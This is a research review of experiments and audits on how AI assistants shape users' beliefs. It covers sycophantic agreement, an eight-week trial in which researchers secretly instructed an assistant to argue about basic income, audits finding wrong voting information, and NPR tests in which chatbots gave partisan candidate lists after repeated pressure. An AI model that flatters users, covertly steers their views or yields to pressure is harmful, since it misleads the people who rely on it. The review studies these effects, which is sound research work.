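The effects were smaller, though still large for a short conversation, when people discussed their own conflicts, presumably because they knew more about what had happened than the assistant did. In the imagined disputes, participants also wrote to the other person. Of those who had read approving replies, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproving ones. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

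Whether the reply's tone was warm or mechanical made no detectable difference to these judgments, and neither did telling people that a human had written it. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the AI's approval influenced them just as much.

The main weakness is that the live chats had no neutral assistant for comparison. The researchers prompted one assistant to treat the user's conduct as justified and the other to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The difference of 1.03 points could therefore mean that approval made people more self-righteous, that criticism made them more contrite, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that users often took neutral replies as approval.

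A later experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did include a neutral assistant. Among 1,099 people who had a single conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic assistant did not make them blame the other person more, or make them less likely to consider that person's perspective, than the neutral one did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two studies do not contradict each other. But the newer result suggests that disapproval may have produced a good part of the earlier difference. If so, a sycophantic assistant harms users mostly by depriving them of useful criticism.

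### Whether users want agreement

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' studies rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to use the approving assistant again. In an experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those people were more likely than the others to say they chose their assistant because it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave objective advice.

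Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite at a higher level of sycophancy. Their participants considered the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The findings are compatible if people like validation only up to a point, since the ordinary assistant already gave a good deal of it. Companies would then have an incentive to keep their assistants agreeable but little reason to make them more so.

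### Three weeks of agreement

One conversation may be too short for an assistant's agreement to strengthen people's views, so Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant talked to it every other day about topics such as relationships, careers and habits.

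Participants with the sycophantic assistant were no more certain of their perspectives than those with the neutral one, and certainty did not build up over the three weeks. They were more certain than those with the challenging assistant, so the result again depends on the comparison. They did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person (a difference of 0.06 SD, p = 0.26), unlike participants in Rathje and colleagues' single-session experiments.

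The only changes concerned relationships. People who used the sycophantic assistant were less satisfied with their social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask the assistant for personal advice as to ask friends or family. This could affect beliefs indirectly, because friends and relatives are often the people who point out that someone is wrong.

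The experiment does not rule out hardening in other settings. The clearest effects Ibrahim and colleagues detected were around 0.2 SD, so they could have missed smaller ones. The assistants kept no memory between sessions, and the topics were personal, not political. The experiment therefore did not test what happens when a user repeatedly discusses a favorite theory with an assistant that remembers it.

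### Debates in which the assistant gives way

An assistant that starts out disagreeing can become more agreeable as the conversation goes on. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 Americans to consider one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether schools should require community service. Some debated the topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which the researchers had set up to take the opposite side. Others read an opposing statement and could search the web.

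On a five-point scale, the assistant's position moved by 1.20 points during the debate, usually towards the user's. It moved by 1.46 points when the researchers gave it personal information about the user. The users' positions changed by 0.12 points more than those of people who read the statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.48).

People may still have responded to the arguments. Those who only read the statement changed their rating by an average of 0.75 points, although some of that may be because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. The experiment was too small to measure precisely how much debate adds to the effect of reading. The difference of 0.12 points is 3% of the scale's range, close to the advantage of about 3 points out of 100 that Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversation over text with far more participants. The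 two figures are only roughly comparable, because Jiang and colleagues counted movement in either direction.

The assistant's shift is clearer, but its size also needs careful interpretation because the assistant began near one end of the scale and had far more room to move towards the user than away. On average it moved towards neutral and did not switch sides. Users noticed the gap closing but underestimated by how much. A user might conclude that their arguments had survived a serious challenge, when the challenge had weakened during the conversation.

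In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 students talk with a chatbot about whether economic growth helps environmental protection. The chatbot always opposed the student, always agreed, or gave arguments on both sides. It ran on GPT-3.5, a much older model.

| Chatbot | Students who changed their stance |
|---|---|
| Opposing | 16 of 27 (59%) |
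| Balanced | 9 of 29 (31%) |
| Reinforcing | 9 of 27 (33%) |

The opposing chatbot changed more students' minds than the balanced one did, but students trusted it less. The difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots fell just short of the usual threshold for significance. The reinforcing and balanced chatbots had almost the same result, which is consistent with the idea that agreement doesn't change views. However, Song and colleagues recorded only whether a student was for, against or undecided, so they would not have detected a supporter's view becoming stronger.

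The students then discussed the topic with a person who kept disagreeing with them. Those who had used the reinforcing chatbot expressed agreement with this person in 49% of exchanges, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. At least in this small study, having a chatbot agree with them did not make people more stubborn in their next conversation, and they may have copied the chatbot's agreeable manner.

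### Hardening views or leaving them alone

Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies comes from their different comparison groups. People who use an assistant that agrees with them end up with clearly different views from people who use one that challenges them. When the comparison is a neutral assistant or no assistant, most of the differences in certainty, blame and choices are small or absent. The best evidence that sycophantic assistants harden people's views is Rathje and colleagues' finding on political attitudes, which depends on chatbots that presented one side's facts.

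Whether agreement should strengthen a belief depends on how much information it carries. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

odds after = odds before × (chance of agreement if the claim is true ÷ chance of agreement if it is false)

Suppose an assistant agrees with 95% of true claims and 80% of false ones. Its agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.19, so a user who expects this flattery and was 50% sure should become about 54% sure, which is almost harmless. A user who takes the reply as an independent opinion, wrongly thinking the assistant agrees with only 20% of false claims, would be seriously misled, multiplying the odds by 4.75 and becoming 83% sure.

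Conlon and Schwardmann propose this kind of explanation for their results. It fits their finding that AI advice made choices converge more among people who used AI at least weekly, who may have learned to discount its praise. But experience does not reliably protect people, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often described the sycophantic assistant as objective or honest.

Repeated agreement could have a larger effect. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a theoretical model in which an assistant affirms a user's hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the assistant affirms that too. In this model, even a perfectly rational user can become increasingly confident in a false belief. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) studied a related problem using a puzzle in which people try to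 discover a hidden rule. People tend to test only examples that fit their own guess, and Conlon and Schwardmann report that AI use may make this worse.

A model can show that a spiral is possible but not how often it happens. Ibrahim and colleagues saw no build-up of certainty over three weeks, which is evidence against a spiral being the typical outcome. But a trial of 1,364 people could miss rare cases. If a spiral affected one user in 10,000, the trial would probably include none of them, while 100,000 of ChatGPT's billion weekly users would be affected.

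### Comparison with a feed of like-minded posts

Social media feeds can also surround people with agreement. Nyhan and colleagues found that reducing like-minded posts on Facebook had no measurable effect on attitudes, but they did not test an increase. The strongest evidence on assistants comes from increasing agreement, which Rathje and colleagues found made views more extreme. No single experiment has yet tested agreement from both feeds and assistants.

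In a feed, agreement comes from other people, so users can infer that their view is common, and perhaps that their friends would object if they gave it up. An assistant's agreement carries no such social pressure, but it can seem impartial, which a partisan post seldom does. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the reply had more influence on people who considered its source objective.

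A feed can only show people agreement with views that somebody has already posted, whereas an assistant can agree with an idea that nobody else holds. It also agrees in private, where no one else can reply. In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose restoring some of the missing disagreement by having several AI personas with different viewpoints answer side by side. Their paper is a review of existing research, so the proposal still needs testing. Song and colleagues' balanced chatbot is a rough precedent. Students trusted it more than the opposing chatbot, but it changed no more minds than the one that always agreed.

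## Field experiments on assistants in ordinary use

In nearly all experiments on assistants so far, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. A company that wanted to sway its users would have to wait for them to raise the right subject, or have the assistant raise it and risk seeming odd. In May 2025 Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, began raising claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball.

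In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave people an assistant for everyday use and secretly instructed some versions of it to argue about universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.

### A hidden instruction about basic income

The researchers built an assistant with many of ChatGPT's features, including web search and voice conversations. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 by default, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, the assistant said nothing unusual about universal basic income (UBI) to any participant. Participants got used to the assistant, and their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

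In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups:

- **Stealth persuasion (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of UBI whenever the subject fitted naturally.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instruction.
- **Open persuasion (632 people).** These people also used the ordinary assistant for eight weeks. During the final survey they then had one conversation with a chatbot that plainly argued against their view of UBI.

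Participants could use the assistant for whatever they liked, and earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. The hidden instruction allowed the assistant to mention UBI briefly, at most once per conversation, when the user was already discussing something like jobs, taxes or automation. If a second AI model flagged a mention in the last paragraph of a reply as forced, the platform deleted that paragraph before the user saw it.

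Velez and colleagues chose universal basic income (UBI) because an assistant should have been able to shift views on it easily. Many people's views on UBI are not firmly set, because politicians have said little about it. It is also relevant to many everyday conversations. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

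### How far views moved

The final survey asked whether the government should provide a basic income, whether it should pay all adult citizens about $1,500 a month, and whether everyone should be guaranteed enough to live on. The table shows how far answers moved towards the side the assistant argued for, with 95% intervals where available.

| Measure | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One open conversation |
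|---|---|---|
| All three questions, in SD | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| All three questions, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Share taking the assigned side on $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1.0 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

One open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. Both estimates come from the same pool of participants, so the comparison is better than one between separate studies. About 81% of each group completed the final survey, so uneven dropout is unlikely to explain the gap.

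The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers' one-sided test, which checks only for movement in the predicted direction, gave p = 0.025. A conventional two-sided test would give about 0.05.

The stealth assistant moved opponents of UBI by 0.057 SD and supporters by only 0.022. The open conversation moved supporters further than opponents (0.42 against 0.22), so supporters were not harder to persuade. The likelier reason is that the assistant fitted arguments for UBI into conversations more easily than arguments against it. People assigned to hear the case for UBI averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those assigned to hear the case against. The negative mentions also often began by conceding UBI's benefits.

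### Why the hidden argument did so little

Part of the answer is that the argument reached people slowly and rarely. The stealth group held about 65 conversations per person, and the assistant raised UBI in about 3.4% of them, or roughly two per person. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. This nearly doubled the share reached, but 40% of the stealth group still never saw UBI mentioned.

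Rarity cannot explain the whole gap, however. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. The effect among those reached is therefore

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

or 0.068 in the researchers' unrounded calculation, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.14. That is about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

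The mentions were also short. In the median stealth conversation, the assistant spent only 54 words on sentences that named UBI, about a quarter of the 212 in the median open one. But people whose assistant argued its side at least once averaged nearly three such conversations, so they read roughly 150 words of argument in total. If only the number of words mattered, their views should have shifted more than they did. A remark about UBI at the end of an answer about mortgages probably gets less attention than a conversation about UBI itself, in which the chatbot can also answer objections.

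Timing probably mattered too. People in the open group answered the survey questions right after their conversation, while many in the stealth group had last read about UBI weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues looked separately at people whose conversations had a natural opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey. Their estimates divide the tenfold gap into three steps.

| Whose views | Effect, in SD | Compared with the row above |
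|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the stealth group | 0.034 | – |
| Those whom the argument reached | 0.068 | 2.0 times |
| Those reached, with an opening in the last 24 hours | 0.14 | 2.1 times |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 2.6 times |

By these figures, limited reach, fading and the weakness of each mention contributed about equally. This split is rough because the third row covers a self-selected quarter of respondents, and its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.24.

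The researchers also tested whether people who had a greater number of persuasive conversations changed their views more. They replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how often UBI would come up. The third of the group with the highest predictions later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but their views did not change more.

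The lack of a clear difference between the top and bottom thirds is only weak evidence against a cumulative effect. If every persuasive conversation added the same amount, the overall result implies that each added about 0.03 SD. The top third would then have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third. With fewer than 900 people in each third, the trial could easily have missed a difference that small.

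The weekly surveys have the same problem. Seven of them asked one of the UBI questions during the eight weeks, and the estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no clear effect in any week and no upward trend. When only a third of the group had seen a mention, an effect of 0.068 SD among those who had would have averaged about 0.02 SD across the whole group, which is no bigger than the standard error of each weekly estimate.

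### A hidden argument on an assigned topic

An earlier side experiment on the same platform tested the effect of a hidden instruction when participants were certain to discuss the topic, because the researchers paid them to talk about social media with the assistant. Each participant had one of two versions. For about a week in July, one version argued that social media is good for mental health and avoided volunteering any harms, while the other covered both sides.

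Answers to five questions about social media differed by 0.168 SD between the groups, about five times the stealth effect on UBI. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, or 60% of the original. It stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD for the next few surveys. By the end of September it had shrunk to 0.03 SD and could have been due to chance.

Users did not know about the instruction in either experiment, so secrecy alone does not prevent persuasion. The large difference in results is consistent with hidden arguments working only when the conversation is on a relevant topic. However, the subjects differed, the researchers did not preregister the social media test, and its comparison group heard about the harms of social media as well as the benefits. Some of the 0.168 SD effect may therefore come from the balanced assistant making its users more worried.

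The effect came mainly from two questions about harm. Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had used the one-sided version still agreed less, by about 0.1 SD, that scientists consider social media harmful. This fits the persuasion experiments, where changes in factual beliefs lasted longer than changes in feelings about parties or candidates. It suggests that an assistant arguing one side can alter, for weeks, people's impression of what experts think.

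### Whether users noticed

On average, the stealth group rated the assistant slightly higher than the control group did on trying to persuade them (0.13 SD) and on seeming biased (0.12 SD). Both differences are about an eighth of a point on a five-point scale. The differences were much larger for people who had the open conversation, who rated their chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade and 1.28 SD higher on bias than people who had chatted about autumn.

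The stealth group was also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that this would deter companies, since they could lose customers through covert persuasion. But the stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. The payments gave everyone a reason to stay, so the trial cannot show how many users would have left a commercial product. The drop in willingness was small, and a company with a strong political motive might accept it.

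### What the trial may overstate or understate

Several features of the trial probably made stealth persuasion easier than it would be in practice. Views on the topic should be easy to change, and the researchers paid people to keep using the assistant and changed the platform halfway through to create more openings for persuasion. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

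Other features of the study also reduced the effect. The researchers kept the instruction mild to avoid suspicion. They did not give the assistant biased sources or train the models to be more persuasive, although such training worked well in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Participants had used the assistant for only about four weeks, and the consent form had told them that they might encounter persuasive information.

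That notice may have made some participants wary. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that a strong warning about political bias weakened an assistant's influence, and Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, report that a general warning did too. In those experiments people read the warning shortly before the conversation, whereas Velez and colleagues' participants had read the consent form weeks earlier, so the notice probably had less effect.

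The trial also tested only one way of using an assistant for propaganda, which was inserting a topic when the conversation offered an opening. An assistant could instead slant its answers to questions that users already ask. If it described every economic policy from one political side, it could influence people each time they asked about the economy. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's default summaries of historical events shifted opinions slightly without anyone adding a topic. Velez and colleagues respond that a broad slant would give outside auditors more chances to detect it, which is plausible if somebody audits the answers regularly.

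It is not known how long the effects last. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the first but cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small, which left the open conversation without a follow-up too. If the open conversation's effect of 0.36 SD faded as quickly as GPT-4o's did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it would shrink to about 0.13 to 0.15 SD after a month, roughly four times the stealth effect measured at the end of the eight weeks.

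Despite these reservations, the trial is strong evidence that survey experiments overstate how much assistants change political views in ordinary use. It supports the view of sceptics such as Simon that the main constraint on persuasion is a lack of opportunities. It also suggests that a brief mention persuades much less than a full conversation, even when it reaches someone.

### Memory and repeated conversations

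Commercial assistants can keep information about their users for months, which might make them more persuasive than newly built ones. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested the effects of such personalisation, though on relationship advice instead of politics. For 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, 992 people discussed topics such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained relationship with an assistant. One group's assistant had information from the earlier sessions, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third's had no information about the user.

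As the days passed, participants in all three groups felt closer to the assistant and rated it as more competent and useful. Personalisation made no detectable difference to these trends, even though people clearly noticed it. In a test at the end, participants had to list alternative uses for a household item, and the AI offered suggestions. Personalisation did not make them accept more of its impossible suggestions. People whose assistant had a memory did accept more of its plausible ones (0.17 SD), but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and could be due to chance.

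Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure matters more than personalisation. Their evidence about personalisation is stronger than their evidence about exposure, because they randomly assigned the type of assistant but gave everyone five sessions. Ratings might also have risen because people got used to the questions or preferred the later topics.

In the first session, people with either kind of personalised assistant were less inclined to take its advice (by 0.35 and 0.41 SD). The researchers suggest that an assistant can feel intrusive if it already seems to know its user, but this cannot explain the result for the memory group, whose assistant had no memories stored yet. They acknowledge that the instructions on how to personalise may have changed the assistant's behaviour from the start.

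These results give little reason to think that Velez and colleagues would have found a much larger effect with a more personalised assistant. The evidence is indirect, since taking advice about a friend differs from changing one's mind about a policy. However, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that information about the user added little to political persuasion.

A longer trial did find that one belief changed with repeated use. In Kirk, Davidson and colleagues' *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings so that it was either warm and friendly, and claimed to have feelings and experiences, or cold and formal. After a month, people who used the warm versions scored 4.9 percentage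 points higher than people who used the cold ones on a measure of belief that AI is actually conscious. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation, and the difference a month later was 0.9 points, which could have been due to chance.

Kirk and colleagues infer that belief in AI consciousness needs repeated interaction to develop, but a single conversation may have had an effect that faded over the month. They did not randomly assign people between the two trials, and the cold versions may have lowered this belief while the warm ones raised it. But the assistant's manner was present in every conversation, unlike the mentions of UBI, so an assistant may influence beliefs about AI itself more easily than beliefs about a policy that rarely comes up.

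Half of these participants discussed UK policy with the assistant, but the main results concern attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI, not views on those policies. Other long trials have measured similar outcomes. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues followed 981 people for four weeks and measured outcomes such as emotional dependence and problematic use. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that 28 days of ChatGPT conversations shifted people's preferences towards AI support, even though the researchers had assigned the conversations. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial, a sycophantic assistant did not change people's intellectual humility (their willingness to accept that they might be wrong) compared with a neutral one.

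### Eight weeks of an assistant beside seven weeks of a feed

The closest comparison for the UBI trial is Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X's algorithmic feed, which lasted about as long and also took place during ordinary use. The feed's effect was more than three times as large, but the experiments differed in almost every other respect.

| | Assistant with a hidden instruction | X's algorithm switched on |
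|---|---|---|
| Length | Eight weeks | About seven weeks |
| Participants | Voters in three states who signed up for a new assistant | American X users who had chosen the chronological feed |
| What changed | Brief arguments about one policy | The selection and order of all posts |
| Amount of relevant material | UBI in about 3.4% of conversations | Politics in nearly half of posts |
| Outcome | Views on UBI | Views on policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine |
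| Direction of the effect | Against the user's earlier view | Towards conservative positions |
| Effect, in SD | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) |

The comparison is particularly uneven because the assistant always argued against what the user already thought, unless the user was neutral. The feed seems to have mainly affected Republicans and independents, so it may often have moved people further in a direction they already leaned, which is probably easier.

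Chance could also account for much of the difference. If we treat the two estimates as measuring the same thing, the gap between them is about 0.09 SD, with a rough interval from 0 to 0.18. The 0.12 SD effect is one of the largest on political attitudes in any experiment on live feeds. Switching X's algorithm off had no clear effect, and neither did changing the feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Compared with those results, the assistant's 0.034 SD does not look unusually small.

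The comparison suggests that a channel can influence people through sheer volume, without a sustained argument. X's users saw political posts whenever they opened the app, while most of the assistant's users were using it for something else. That difference would shrink if assistants became people's main source of news.

Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what years of use would do. Gauthier and colleagues told PsyPost (2026) that their effects were small by the usual conventions but had emerged after only seven weeks, while people have been using algorithmic feeds for years. They also identified a way the feed's influence could outlast the algorithm, through the accounts people started to follow. An assistant's stored memories might also prolong its influence if they recorded a user's changed opinions and shaped later answers. To test this, researchers would need to remove the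 hidden instruction, leave the memories in place and survey people again months later.

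## What usage records, surveys and audits show

In the eight-week trial of stealth persuasion, the assistant had few chances to argue about basic income because its users seldom raised related subjects. Surveys and usage records show whether the same is true of commercial products and how many people use each channel for politics. Audits test the quality of the answers those people get.

### How many people use each channel for politics

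Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible British voters in the four days after the general election of July 2024. About 1,000 of them used chatbots, and 32% of those users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had asked one about current affairs or political issues before the election.

When asked in the same survey which sources they had used for political information over the previous four weeks, only 9% of respondents named chatbots. Some people who had asked a chatbot about the news probably did not think of it as a political source. The 9% figure is better for comparing channels because the same question covered all of them. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a similar question from a May 2026 Change Research poll of 1,892 registered American voters.

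| Source of political information | British voters who used it before the 2024 election | American voters likely to use it to learn about candidates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chatbots | 9% | 15% |
| Search engines | 29% | 62% |
| Social media | 36% | 53% |

In both Britain and the United States, search and social media each had three to four times as many users as chatbots. The table doesn't show how fast chatbot use is growing, because the British respondents reported what they had done, while the American respondents predicted what they would do.

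Among American voters under 35, 21% expected to use a chatbot and 69% social media. The article argues that chatbot users could decide close races, partly because they are disproportionately young and non-white, and these groups include some of the most persuadable voters of recent elections. However, only 9% of people undecided about the congressional election expected to ask a chatbot about candidates, compared with 15% of Democratic voters and 17% of Republican voters.

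About half of American adults use chatbots, and 42% of those users search for information with them, according to a 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited by McQue in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). That is roughly 21% of adults, but the figure includes searches on all subjects, not just politics.

AI summaries may reach more voters than chatbots, because people see them without asking. Nobody outside Google knows what share of political searches produce a summary. If a third of the voters who planned to use Google Search saw a summary on a political query, they would make up about 21% of all voters, a larger share than planned to use a chatbot.

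### Why usage records give much smaller shares

Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, has published the most detailed records of political use. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week, and *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) added figures for Election Day, 3 November. The table gives shares of American conversations on Claude's consumer app.

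| Subject of the conversation | One week in September | Election Day |
|---|---|---|
| Politics, public policy or social issues | 5.75% | About 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | More than 5% |
| Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% | – |

The 0.51% may seem to contradict the surveys, but a share of conversations is a different quantity from a share of people:

share of conversations = share of users who ask × (political conversations per asker ÷ conversations per user)

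Suppose 100 people each have 40 conversations with an assistant in a month, and 20 of those people each ask it one question about an election. A survey would find that 20% of users had asked about the election. The company's records would show 20 election conversations out of 4,000, or 0.5%. Both figures would be correct, and the gap between them would grow if people began using the assistant more for work.

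The smallest number in the table is one request for a voting recommendation in every 10,000 conversations. By the same arithmetic, about one in 250 of these users would make such a request each month. If half of American adults used assistants this way, around half a million of them would ask for a voting recommendation in a month. That is a lot of people, but few compared with the number who see political posts in a feed.

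Estimates of political use also depend heavily on how politics is defined. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026) used a separate set of Anthropic's data from April and May, in which each conversation had one main subject. Politics made up about 0.5% of American conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. The September figure of 5.75% is more than ten times higher, but it covers any conversation that touched on politics, policy or social issues, including academic research and help with government services. Most of the difference probably comes from the definitions, not from growing interest over the summer.

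Despite that difference, the two analyses roughly agree about advice. Political conversations made up 0.5% of all conversations in the spring data. Only 3% of these political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, which is 0.015% of all conversations, while nearly half produced an explanation.

Small classification errors can distort the figures for such rare categories. Anthropic's research tool has Claude read a sample of conversations and answer fixed questions about each one. If Claude wrongly flagged one conversation in 10,000 as a request for a voting recommendation, those errors alone would produce a figure of 0.01%. Claude could also miss requests that users worded indirectly. The figure is good evidence that such requests were rare, but their exact rate is uncertain.

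Claude's users may not be typical of people who use AI assistants. Business operations and homework are among their most common subjects, and people who use other assistants mainly for everyday questions might raise politics more often.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* argues that even a small political share can matter. It draws a parallel with Facebook, whose executives used to point out that politics was only about 6% of what people saw. Claude's share is similar, at 5.75%. A feed shows users many posts in a single visit, so the same percentage means far more political items. A conversation is longer than a post, though, and the user has chosen its subject.

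### What the answers draw on

An assistant and a search engine can give the same person quite different material. Huang and colleagues compared the 100 websites that each system cited most often across their 11,000 queries. Google's AI Overviews and its ordinary results shared 68% of these sites. The OpenAI model with web search shared only about a quarter of its sites with either.

| Share of citations from | OpenAI model with web search | Google AI Overviews | Ordinary Google results |
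|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedias and reference sites | 27.3% | About 10% | About 10% |
| News outlets | 7.2% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Social media and forums | 0.1% | 8.5% | 13.4% |

On this evidence, someone who moves from Google to an assistant will read less from ordinary people and more from editors. Whether this makes them better informed depends on the question. Encyclopedias are more reliable than forums on most facts, but a forum may be the only place where patients discuss a side effect.

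Huang and colleagues also found that AI systems used social media less in their answers than its place among the citations would suggest. Google's summaries contained fewer words of caution than answers from the OpenAI model without web access, and also fewer words of certainty (0.5% of the text, compared with 1.0%). The summaries therefore sound flatter overall, although the paper describes them as dropping words of caution while keeping words of confidence.

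The queries were general ones that people had typed into Google, and the OpenAI model was GPT-4o mini, which is small and now dated. So the results may not hold for political questions asked of a current assistant.

Few readers check these sources. Huang and colleagues cite a July 2025 Pew finding that people clicked on ordinary results about half as often when a summary appeared. Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment found a drop of about 40%, which suggests that the summary itself causes most of this gap.

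### How assistants handle foreign propaganda

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For example, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery, when in fact Russia had shelled it. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

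The chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it did not challenge the story at all, and a search page failed if every relevant link on it repeated the falsehood. Chatbots failed less often than search pages, but the AI summaries at the top of those pages failed more often. Google's summaries usually corrected the story, but Microsoft Bing's usually did not.

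Both standards were lenient. A page of links passed if it held one sound result, even if most readers would never reach it. A chatbot could pass by adding a doubt at the end, as Meta AI did when it repeated a fabricated magazine report and raised its first caution in the sixth paragraph. Google objected, correctly, that the questions were rare and unrepresentative of normal use. But they concerned false stories that reputable sites had barely covered, and Aslett and colleagues found that searching misled people about such stories. In this test, chatbots with web access did better on these stories than lists of links.

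### Errors about voting

Assistants did worse on the practical details of the 2026 midterms. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned an audit of seven AI platforms, which covered 151,872 answers across 63 closely fought races, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). In the October data, 13.9% of answers to questions about how and when to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have led someone to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of McQue's story.

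Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. An average across platforms is therefore a poor guide to the error rate most voters encountered, which depends on how many people used each one. Anthropic replied that the auditors had sent some questions through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The auditors said they had compared this interface with the one for ordinary users and found similar answers.

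Other audits give different error rates because their questions differed. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports on 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which some chatbots got basic information wrong up to 48% of the time. In early 2024, testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of all answers inaccurate, including one from Meta's Llama 2 that said Californians could vote by text message.

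States United's *AI and Elections* found that answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI were becoming more accurate but were still incomplete and inconsistent. Fewer than half of the nearly 1,000 answers in the study directed voters to their state's official election website. Linking to that site would be a simple remedy, since the link stays correct when a deadline changes.

### Recommendations under pressure

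NPR also tested whether five chatbots would recommend candidates in New York. Reporters posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. Every chatbot declined at first. After two or three more prompts, including that the voter was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave the liberal and the conservative a list of candidates who matched their views, but none gave the independent a list.

OpenAI objected that the test set out to provoke a particular response and did not reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic's 0.01% figure supports that objection, but only on how common such use is. The lists also followed the voter's stated preferences, so in a race between well-known parties they would mostly name people the voter was going to choose anyway.

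The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how David Rand, one of the researchers behind DebunkBot, used AI to prepare for a local school board election without party labels. Rand uploaded an hour-long video of a candidates' forum, asked an AI which candidates best matched his values, and voted accordingly. Friends who followed local politics more closely endorsed the choices. Rand warned that AI tends to describe candidates from the voter's own point of view, which is a mild form of the sycophancy that experiments have measured.

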